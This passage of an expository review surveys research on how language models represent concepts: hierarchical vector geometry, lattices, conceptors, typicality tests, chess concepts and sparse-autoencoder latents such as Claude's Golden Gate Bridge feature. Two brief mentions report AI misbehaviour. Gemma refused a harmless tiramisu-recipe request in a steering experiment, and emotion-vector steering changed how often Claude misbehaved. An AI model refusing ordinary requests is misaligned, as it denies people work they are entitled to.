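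They then prove that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". For example, suppose "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1) and "bird" is (2, −1). "Mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to "animal". The "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a component that distinguishes mammals from other animals. "Bird" minus "mammal" is (0, −2), which is also orthogonal to "animal", so adding the "animal" vector favours neither mammals nor birds. A set of categories forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner for each category. For example, mammals, birds and fish form a triangle.

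To test this on Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scored the remaining words by their inner product with that vector, scaled so that members should score 1 and other words 0. For the noun categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Results for the verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

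They also calculated how adding a vector for one contrast changes the log-odds between words, both for that contrast and for one lower in the hierarchy:

| Vector added | Average change for that contrast | Lower contrast | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 | crystal → food | 0.38 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 | athlete → player | −0.15 |

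The averages match the predictions, but individual results vary. For mammals and reptiles the standard deviation was 1.22, so the "animal" vector favoured some mammals over some reptiles and some reptiles over some mammals, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

### Whether the orthogonality means anything

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the same geometry appears almost everywhere. It found similar orthogonality and polytopes for nonsense categories of unrelated words and for random, untrained word vectors. The causal inner product spreads the word vectors out evenly, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with cosines typically about ±0.02.

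Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. Replacing a category's parent with a random category eliminated the orthogonality, which should have persisted if high dimension were the whole explanation.

The shuffled word vectors were a harder case because they also produced orthogonality. Suppose "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "running" have orthogonal vectors of length 1. A meaningless parent category contains all four words, and a child category contains "dog" and "sandwich". If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the parent is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the child is (½, ½, 0, 0). The parent's inner product with child minus parent is ¼ − ¼ = 0. This orthogonality comes entirely from including the child's words in the parent.

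Park and colleagues therefore estimated parent and child from separately chosen samples of words. If the parent's sample omits "dog", its vector becomes (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the inner product becomes ⅙ − ⅓ = −⅙. In Gemma, the shuffled vectors were no longer orthogonal under this procedure, with cosines of around −0.2, while the cosines for the real vectors stayed close to 0. This is good evidence that the pattern reflects the meanings of the words.

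The pattern may still have a simple source in word co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text. They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in WordNet and falls as that distance grows, the main directions of variation in word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They confirmed this ordering in vectors built from word counts and found a similar pattern in Gemma.

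In vectors calculated from their formula, "animal" was also nearly orthogonal to "mammal" minus "animal". Gemma may therefore have this geometry because of which words occur together, without any mechanism specifically for hierarchies. Earlier work that Nava and Wyart cite gives a similar explanation of "king" and "queen". A model could still use the geometry, but the geometry alone is weak evidence that the model reasons about kinds of animal.

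### Concepts as overlapping regions

Hierarchies cover only one way in which concepts are related. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that combinations of attributes also have a simple geometry. Suppose a direction $d_m$ measures an attribute such as "can fly", and an object has the attribute if its vector exceeds a threshold $\tau_m$ along that direction. The objects that can fly then fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes $Y$ is the region where their half-spaces overlap:

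$$R(Y) = \{v : v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m \text{ for every } m \in Y\}.$$

If doves can fly, wolves can hunt and eagles can do both, the region for flying hunters contains only the eagles. Adding an attribute to a concept never enlarges its region, so the narrower concept lies inside the original one. The concepts form a lattice, an order in which any two concepts have a meet (the most general concept that falls under both) and a join (the most specific concept that covers both). For example, BIRD OF PREY is the meet of BIRD and PREDATOR.

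Xiong proves that thresholded directions always produce such a lattice. But even a random table of objects and attributes produces one, so the proof does not show whether the directions recover the right attributes and categories. Xiong tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using WordNet categories of animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o listed the attributes and decided which objects had them, so the tests measure agreement with another language model as much as with the facts.

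| Task | Xiong's method (F1) | Simpler method based on averages (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects have which attributes | 69.7 to 83.2 | 50.1 to 68.4 |
| Which categories fall under which | 57.1 to 77.1 | 50.6 to 66.7 |

Xiong's method had the best score in every comparison except one, the hierarchy of plants in Mistral-7B, where it got 57.1 against 60.5. It did better on animals, plants and food than on events and cognition, at least in recovering attributes.

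The evidence for combining concepts is weaker. Xiong scores how strongly each concept has each attribute, then takes the smaller of two concepts' scores for their meet and the larger for their join. These two operations should be swapped. If the scores for flying and hunting are (1, 0) for BIRD and (0, 1) for PREDATOR, a bird of prey should have (1, 1), but taking the smaller scores gives (0, 0). The minimum suits an object's degree of membership in two categories, as in fuzzy set theory, but not a list of attributes.

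The method nevertheless ranked the correct meets and joins from WordNet higher than simpler methods did. Some of its answers are sensible, such as "predator", "animal" and "canine" for the join of "dog" and "wolf". But for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" it lists "horse", "pony" and "stallion", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra. These look more like words similar to "horse" than like an intersection.

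### AND, OR and NOT for subspaces

Conceptors, which Herbert Jaeger introduced for an earlier kind of neural network, offer another way to combine concepts. A conceptor is a matrix that preserves the directions in which a concept's activations are large and weakens the others. It multiplies the activation along each of these directions by

$$\frac{s}{s + \alpha^{-2}},$$

where $s$ is the average squared activation along the direction and $\alpha$ controls how much passes through. A factor near 1 preserves a direction, and a factor near 0 suppresses it.

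NOT replaces a factor $a$ with $1 - a$. If two conceptors have the same main directions, AND combines their factors $a$ and $b$ into $1/(1/a + 1/b - 1)$. OR follows from these, because "A or B" means that it isn't the case that both are absent. In an example with three directions:

| Direction | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
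| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) used these operations to steer Gemma-2-2B-IT. They wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had four answers, of which one expressed both concepts, two expressed one each, and one was neutral.

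For political leaning and sentiment, AND raised the average probability of the answer expressing both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, AND raised the average probability of the answer expressing both from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. The effects are modest, especially since they come from the best settings for each method. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did not test OR.

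They attribute the difference between the pairs to overlap. AND preserves only what two conceptors share, and the main directions for abortion and LGBTQ rights overlapped by about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for politics and sentiment. This dependence on overlap makes AND a poor model of conjunction. GREY and CAT can vary independently, so on Park and colleagues' account their directions should be orthogonal, and AND would then suppress both. Xiong's regions don't have this problem, because a vector can exceed one threshold for grey and another for cats even when the two directions are orthogonal.

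Each conceptor covers both ends of its scale, so the sentiment conceptor represents both positive and negative sentiment. As a result, "politics AND sentiment" is closer to a pair of topics than to a thought such as "this left-wing policy is good".

### From grey cats to small elephants

Overlapping regions can explain the concept GREY CAT and the inference from "this is a grey cat" to "this is a grey animal". Like set intersection, they can include guppies among pet fish, but they don't explain why guppies are such good examples of pet fish.

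Regions can't account for relative adjectives. The region for ELEPHANT lies inside the one for ANIMAL, so any elephant in the region for SMALL also counts as a small animal, wherever the threshold for SMALL is. A model could use a different threshold for each noun, but the half-spaces don't determine what those thresholds would be. Regions also have the same problem with FAKE GUN as sets do.

Regions for single objects also leave out relations between objects, such as which of two animals chased the other. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind treat concepts as static, although context may change them, and that some concepts need more than one dimension.

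Even for conjunction, the tests on word vectors are only a first step. Park and colleagues and Xiong mostly studied the vectors of existing words and names, which a model could learn to arrange from how people use those words and names. Learning where "eagle" belongs among birds and predators doesn't show that a model can work out what an unfamiliar phrase means.

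## Whether language models group and rank birds as people do

People agree that robins and penguins are both birds and that a robin is the better example. Park and colleagues' "animal" vector is meant to measure only category membership. Researchers get very different answers about whether language models also rank a category's members as people do, depending on how they extract the concept from the model.

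### Rosch's ratings as a test

Eleanor Rosch gave people a category name and a list of items, and asked them to rate how good an example each item was. The ratings predict behaviour in other tasks. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is one, and they tend to name robins earlier when listing birds.

A definition of BIRD could sort animals correctly without producing this ranking, so the ranking tests whether a model has learned how people organise a category internally. A model that fails the test may still correctly identify which animals are birds.

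### Boundaries without rankings

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran this test on more than 40 language models. They digitised two of Rosch's datasets, from 1973 and 1975, and one from 1978 by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated oranges as typical fruits and squashes as poor examples.

Most of the models were decoders, which predict the next word. These included Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. Others were encoders such as BERT, which process a whole text at once. For comparison, Shani and colleagues included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. For every item, they took a static vector from each language model's input layer, which doesn't depend on context. They also took contextual vectors from the later layers, using sentences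 like "This is a robin."

To test category boundaries, the researchers used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for static vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. But the paper's breakdown by dataset is hard to reconcile with the average for static vectors. It gives BERT-large between 0.16 and 0.27, and most Llama and Qwen models less than 0.1.

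For typicality, they measured the cosine similarity between an item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. (The captions of their results tables mention similarity to the centre of a cluster instead.) Suppose the rankings for four birds are:

| | robin | eagle | chicken | penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
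| Model | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation is calculated from the differences $d$ between the ranks of the $n$ items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (4+1+1+4)}{4 \times 15} = 0.$$

This model's ranking is unrelated to the human one, yet all four words could still be much closer to "bird" than to "furniture". These are some of the correlations for static vectors:

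| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The rankings were usually even worse in the layers that clustered the items best. In BERT-large, the correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that sparse latents didn't help either.

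### Whether models compress too much

Shani and colleagues explain this result by a trade-off between compression and meaning. A good set of categories should be simple, but the items in each category should also be similar. For $n$ items with vectors $e_i$, sorted into categories $c$ with $n_c$ members and average vectors $\bar e_c$, they define

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}.$$

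Lower values are better, and they set $\beta$ to 1. For example, suppose the vectors have a single entry, which is 0 for "robin", 1 for "penguin", 10 for "chair" and 11 for "table":

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| Birds and furniture | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Every item alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that are more useful for flexible reasoning.

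The comparison favours the models, however. Distortion is calculated from vectors, and people supplied only category labels, so the human categories must be scored using the model's vectors. K-means chooses its clusters to minimise distortion among those same vectors. If a model places "penguin" near "iceberg", for example, k-means can group them even though people put them in different categories. The human categories were therefore almost bound to score worse, whatever people's concepts are like. The score also didn't correlate significantly with the results of 13 models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.20).

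### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave models a reverse dictionary task, in which the model has to produce a word, such as "moon", from a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The prompt begins with example descriptions paired with their words. They treat the vector that the model computes from the final description, just before it produces the word, as its representation of the concept.

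Llama 3 70B named 79.5% of the objects correctly with one example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24. In another test, the prompt paired the description with a wrong label, such as a random capital letter. The model copied the label when this was the only example, but it gave the right word more often as the number of correct examples for other objects grew, so it was doing more than copying from the prompt.

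The vectors also matched human judgments better than older word vectors did:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for pairs of words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Which of three objects is the odd one out (% agreement) | 52.4 | 43.5 |
| Assigning objects to categories (% correct) | 90.6 | 77.9 |

Guessing would get a third of the odd-one-out choices right, and inconsistency in people's own choices limits accuracy to about 68%. Xu and colleagues also predicted people's ratings of particular features, such as the speed of animals, for 52 pairs of a category and a feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.82.

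They then used the vectors to predict fMRI recordings of brain activity in three people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions succeeded across much of the visual cortex, especially in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. This shows that the vectors share information with the brain's responses. But the predictions came from a fitted linear model, which is a kind of probe, so they don't show that the brain and the language model use the information in the same way.

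### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models recover categories, and Xu and colleagues didn't test typicality. They also used a different task, in which the model is about to produce a word such as "robin". The vector at that point has to identify the bird, whereas a decoder's input vector for "robin" only has to be useful to later layers, which can add information about robins when it is needed.

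Single words can also be ambiguous. Rosch's 1973 list of birds included "bat" as a very poor example. People could tell from the list that this meant the animal, but the sentence "This is a bat" could equally refer to sports equipment. Shani and colleagues think ambiguity is too rare in their data to explain the results, since half the words they could look up have no more than two senses in WordNet. People's judgments depend on context too. In *Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space*, Starr, Winship and van Schijndel (2026) asked 69 people to arrange words on a screen by similarity. People who had placed "bank" near "waterfall" and "rapids" often moved it after words such as "library" and "hospital" appeared.

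Comparing items with the category's name may matter even more. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* compares similarity judgments for pairs of objects. For objects of the same category, GloVe's vectors correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings. In Shani and colleagues' typicality test, GloVe's correlation was only 0.32 to 0.35. The two tests used different items, but a model can evidently represent how members of a category resemble one another without placing the best examples closest to the category's name.

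Models also did well when asked about similarity. For objects in the same category, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For objects in different categories, the correlations were only 0.50 and 0.61. In Shani and colleagues' study, by contrast, models did better on the boundaries between categories than on the structure within them.

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a feature, and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. Both likelihoods are closely related to typicality. Across models, the correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.78 and 0.77, although the static vectors of Qwen models barely reflect typicality. These models seem to contain much of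 the relevant information without storing it as closeness to the word "bird". Running Rosch's items through the reverse dictionary task would test this more directly.

### Colour, texture and learning from pictures

In the odd-one-out test, Llama erred most often where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues also compared its vectors with vectors derived from people's similarity judgments. The two sets differed most on colour, followed by texture and shape, and the human-derived vectors predicted activity in the brain's early visual areas better than Llama's did. People blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour, so text may be a poor source of this information.

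Models can still do well on broader sensory properties. People rate "bicycle" at 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" at 3.42. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated them 7 and 2.96, a larger difference, while a model with 3 billion parameters rated them almost the same, at 4.73 and 4.50.

Training on pictures may bring a language model's typicality rankings closer to people's. Shani and colleagues tested the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. One version, with only 63 million parameters, had the second-highest typicality correlation on Rosch's 1973 data, 0.527 against 0.528 for another version. On the other two datasets it did worse than Word2Vec, which was trained only on text, so training on pictures can't fully explain the result. Language may also improve vision models. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared,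 multidimensional space* compares vision networks with the same architecture and training pictures. Those trained on a language model's embeddings matched people's similarity judgments better than those trained on category labels.

### Chess concepts that people lack

Comparisons with human judgments can't reveal concepts that people don't have. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs play far better than people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper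 layers. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts or encode the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched directly for unfamiliar concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and represent it as a vector. This definition is close to the one used in interpretability, except that people needn't have a name for the concept.

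AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones. If $z_t^+$ is the activation vector after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ the one after $t$ moves of a worse one, they looked for a vector $v$ with

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t,$$

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of its entries as small as possible. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so a useful solution needs some margin.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

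Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if positions illustrating the concept helped another AI agent learn to play such positions, and if the vector contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, most players would attack the enemy king by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. They describe the concept only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, because they think a precise label would oversimplify it.

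Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried again. All four improved, though Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the players may have partly learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts. The concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in unusual ways, so in the philosophers' terms, the grandmasters may have learned new complex concepts made from parts they already had.

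Contradictions among the concepts people have may help them work out which concept they are missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and expects that moving closer to one pole always means moving away from the other. A dive into the ocean brings them closer to both poles, which reveals that they lack the concept of depth.

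### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for such concepts. If researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it may not. One objection is that a long description in ordinary English would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people would find it hard to talk about houses without the word "house", and couldn't form words like "houseboat" from a description.

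They also reject the idea that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow, because superhuman systems will know things that people don't. Xu and colleagues' results suggest convergence for everyday objects, since the models that did best on the reverse dictionary task also represented the relations between objects most similarly. Both views could be right, because language models learn about cups and robins from human writing, while AlphaZero learned chess without it.

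To show how a new word could work, Hewitt and colleagues added one to the vocabulary of a Gemma model and trained only its input vector. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, using prompts that asked for a response that was "good" in this new sense. When they later asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average for "extremely not good" answers was 3.2, and Gemma refused one such request, for a tiramisu recipe.

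The new word combined with "not" in roughly the right way, even though the training had not included the negated phrase. Steering vectors don't offer this, because the researcher has to subtract the vector, whereas here the model interpreted the negation itself. But the difference in scores is small, and the experiment didn't test whether the word works in more complicated sentences.

### Similarity and combination

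Matching human similarity judgments is weak evidence that a model has concepts in the philosophers' sense. A table of average human ratings for every pair of nouns would match them perfectly, but it couldn't combine PENGUIN with PET. Tests of similarity and typicality mostly use single objects and don't compare complex concepts with their parts.

A better score on Rosch's rankings wouldn't show whether a model has the concept BIRD either, because prototypes have trouble explaining how concepts combine. A goldfish, for example, is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. And if Fodor is right that concepts aren't prototypes, a model could rank penguins as more typical birds than robins and still have the concept BIRD.

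The reverse dictionary task comes closer to testing combination, because the model has to derive one concept from several words. Scrambling the words of a description made Llama less accurate, so Llama used at least some of the description's structure. But a model could guess "moon" from "Earth" and "satellite" in any order. A harder test would use descriptions that differ only in word order, such as "a house for a dog" and "a dog for a house".

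Xu and colleagues add that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text, which could explain some of their failures to combine concepts. *Beyond concreteness* describes research in which models came close to people's ratings of word specificity but had trouble extending the pattern of "olive oil" to a new compound such as "banana oil".

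## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and what sparse autoencoders find

Before using a probe or a concept activation vector, a researcher has to choose a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of directions from a model's activations, and people name them afterwards. The best-known of these directions tracks the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. This direction is a concept in the interpretability sense, and there is a serious argument that it resembles a human concept in other ways.

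### Three topics in two dimensions

The purpose of a sparse autoencoder is to undo superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers but has to record whether a text is about bridges, brains or tennis. It can't give the three topics orthogonal directions, but it can space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{bridges} = (1, 0), \quad \text{brains} = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad \text{tennis} = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

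A later layer can read each topic by taking the inner product with its direction and replacing negative results with 0:

| Topics in the text | Activation vector | Bridges | Brains | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridges and brains | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one topic is present, too low when two are, and useless when three are. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored features are present at once. That is plausible for language, since very few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can be much closer to orthogonal and interfere less.

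Each of the two numbers in the layer mixes several concepts, so neither has a simple meaning by itself. The first, for example, is positive for bridges and negative for both brains and tennis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates how active each latent is for an activation vector $x$:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

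Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are weights that the autoencoder learns, and the maximum is the nonlinearity, which sets negative results to 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = d_0 + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each latent has its own vector $d_i$, and $d_0$ is a constant. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

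The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Including the length of $d_i$ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving an activation and doubling the vector. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest activations.

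Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. To label a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. There are far too many latents to do this by hand, so another language model usually writes the descriptions. Researchers can then test a description by checking whether it predicts which new texts activate the latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in practice, the interpretation depends on a set of examples rather than on the direction. Räz's objection that examples don't determine a concept's meaning therefore also applies to latents.

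### The bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on activation vectors from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the latents turned out to be dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Dead latents (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 |
| 4,194,304 | 35 |
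| 33,554,432 | 65 |

Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstructions may therefore miss a substantial part of what the model computes.

The largest autoencoder had a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated how well about 1,000 of its activations matched this description, the strong ones consistently did. Weaker activations came from similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and tourist attractions. These could reflect the studied model's lower confidence, a less central example, interference, or a flaw in the autoencoder.

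These ratings show that the bridge is usually present when the latent is strongly active. Freiesleben's first condition, coactivation, requires the converse, that the latent be active when the bridge appears in the model's input. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, but they did a basic check with the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Both findings support coactivation.

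The steering experiment bears on Freiesleben's other condition, that the part has a functional role in the model's predictions. Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal activation. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it has none, but the steered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. It also kept bringing unrelated conversations back to the bridge. The direction clearly affects the output, but the model never produces an activation this large on its own, so the experiment provides less evidence about what the latent does when Claude reads an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

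The evidence of a functional role is better for some other latents. One experiment used the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". Templeton and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the probability of "sad" relative to "happy". The two latents with the largest effects responded to people wanting to be alone and to expressions of sadness. This is close to the test Freiesleben describes, because it removes part of a computation the model was already carrying out.

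A latent for addition passed tests of both conditions. It was active on the name of a function that adds two numbers, and on the name of a second function that calls the first. It stayed inactive when the second function called one that multiplies instead. Its activation therefore depended on how the parts of the program fit together, not just on whether a plus sign was nearby. When the researchers forced the latent to be active on code that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3.

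### Emotion vectors in a newer model

More recent causal evidence comes from a study of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), summarised in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026). They identified directions for emotion concepts that generalise across many contexts. Related emotions have similar directions, and the main differences between directions correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. Steering with these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved, which supports the functional role condition.

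The model also has separate representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, so it encodes whose emotions they are as well as which emotions are present in the conversation.

The evidence on what the directions represent is weaker. The researchers derived them from stories whose writer was forbidden to use the word for the emotion or its synonyms, so that the directions would capture the concept rather than the word. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) points out that other words in the stories still indicate the emotion. The example story for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, and it contains many words that often occur near "desperate" in text. In a replication with new stories, averages of static word vectors could also identify the emotion, including in stories on new topics. Vectors for the emotion words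 alone were less accurate, by 0.06 to 0.28, but recovered much of the same information.

A table of word associations can therefore produce most of the evidence for coactivation. It can't explain the steering results, which the replication didn't test. Steering shows that Claude uses the directions, though it might be using them to track a cluster of associated words.

### Why latents may not be the model's own units

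Templeton and colleagues found that larger autoencoders both add new latents and split those found by smaller ones. A group of earthquake latents had no counterpart in the smallest autoencoder. The smallest autoencoder's single San Francisco latent became two in the next and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. If latents were the units in which a model stores its concepts, a larger autoencoder should find the same latents as a smaller one and add some it had missed, without splitting any. It is also unclear which of these counts, if any, is the number of San Francisco concepts in Claude.

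An autoencoder's size also determines which concepts get a latent. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest autoencoder. Rare concepts were missing most often. The researchers estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with around a billion live latents.

A model may have a concept even if the autoencoder has no latent for it, because several latents can specify the concept together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. A larger autoencoder might give the city its own latent. So even a clearly labeled latent could stand for something the model builds from simpler parts, and the autoencoder wouldn't reveal this.

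Another problem, absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Take tennis and tennis rackets, an example that Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* Suppose that a network represents tennis as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if there is a racket. A picture of an empty tennis court gives (1, 0) and a picture of a tennis racket gives (1, 1). Two sets of latents can rebuild both pictures perfectly:

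| Directions of the latents | Activations for the racket picture | Penalty (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "tennis" (1, 0), "racket" (0, 1) | tennis 1, racket 1 | 2 |
| "tennis" (1, 0), "tennis racket" (0.71, 0.71) | tennis 0, tennis racket 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty for the empty court is 1 either way, so training favours the second set. Its "tennis" latent is active for courts but inactive for tennis rackets, because the more specific latent has absorbed that part of its work. Someone who labelled it "tennis" from its strongest examples would probably never notice the gap. (If the data included squash rackets, the separate "racket" latent would be more useful.)

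Any hierarchy creates the same incentive. On Park and colleagues' account, the vector for "mammal" contains the whole vector for "animal", so an autoencoder can reduce its penalty by leaving its "animal" latent inactive for mammals. The model may still represent every mammal as an animal, but readers can no longer see this in the list of active latents. Grandien and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on visual data and found that absorption systematically damaged their hierarchies. They also found a milder form, in which the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens.

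The shape of the region where a latent is active also limits which concepts latents can isolate. With the encoder above, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, like the half-spaces in Xiong's account. The region where several latents are all active is therefore convex. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite set of latents can isolate a concept only if no other inputs lie between its examples, which rules out a concept whose examples surround those of another. This condition fits Gärdenfors's proposal that natural properties are convex. Some concepts also seem to need [a curved arrangement](#) of directions.

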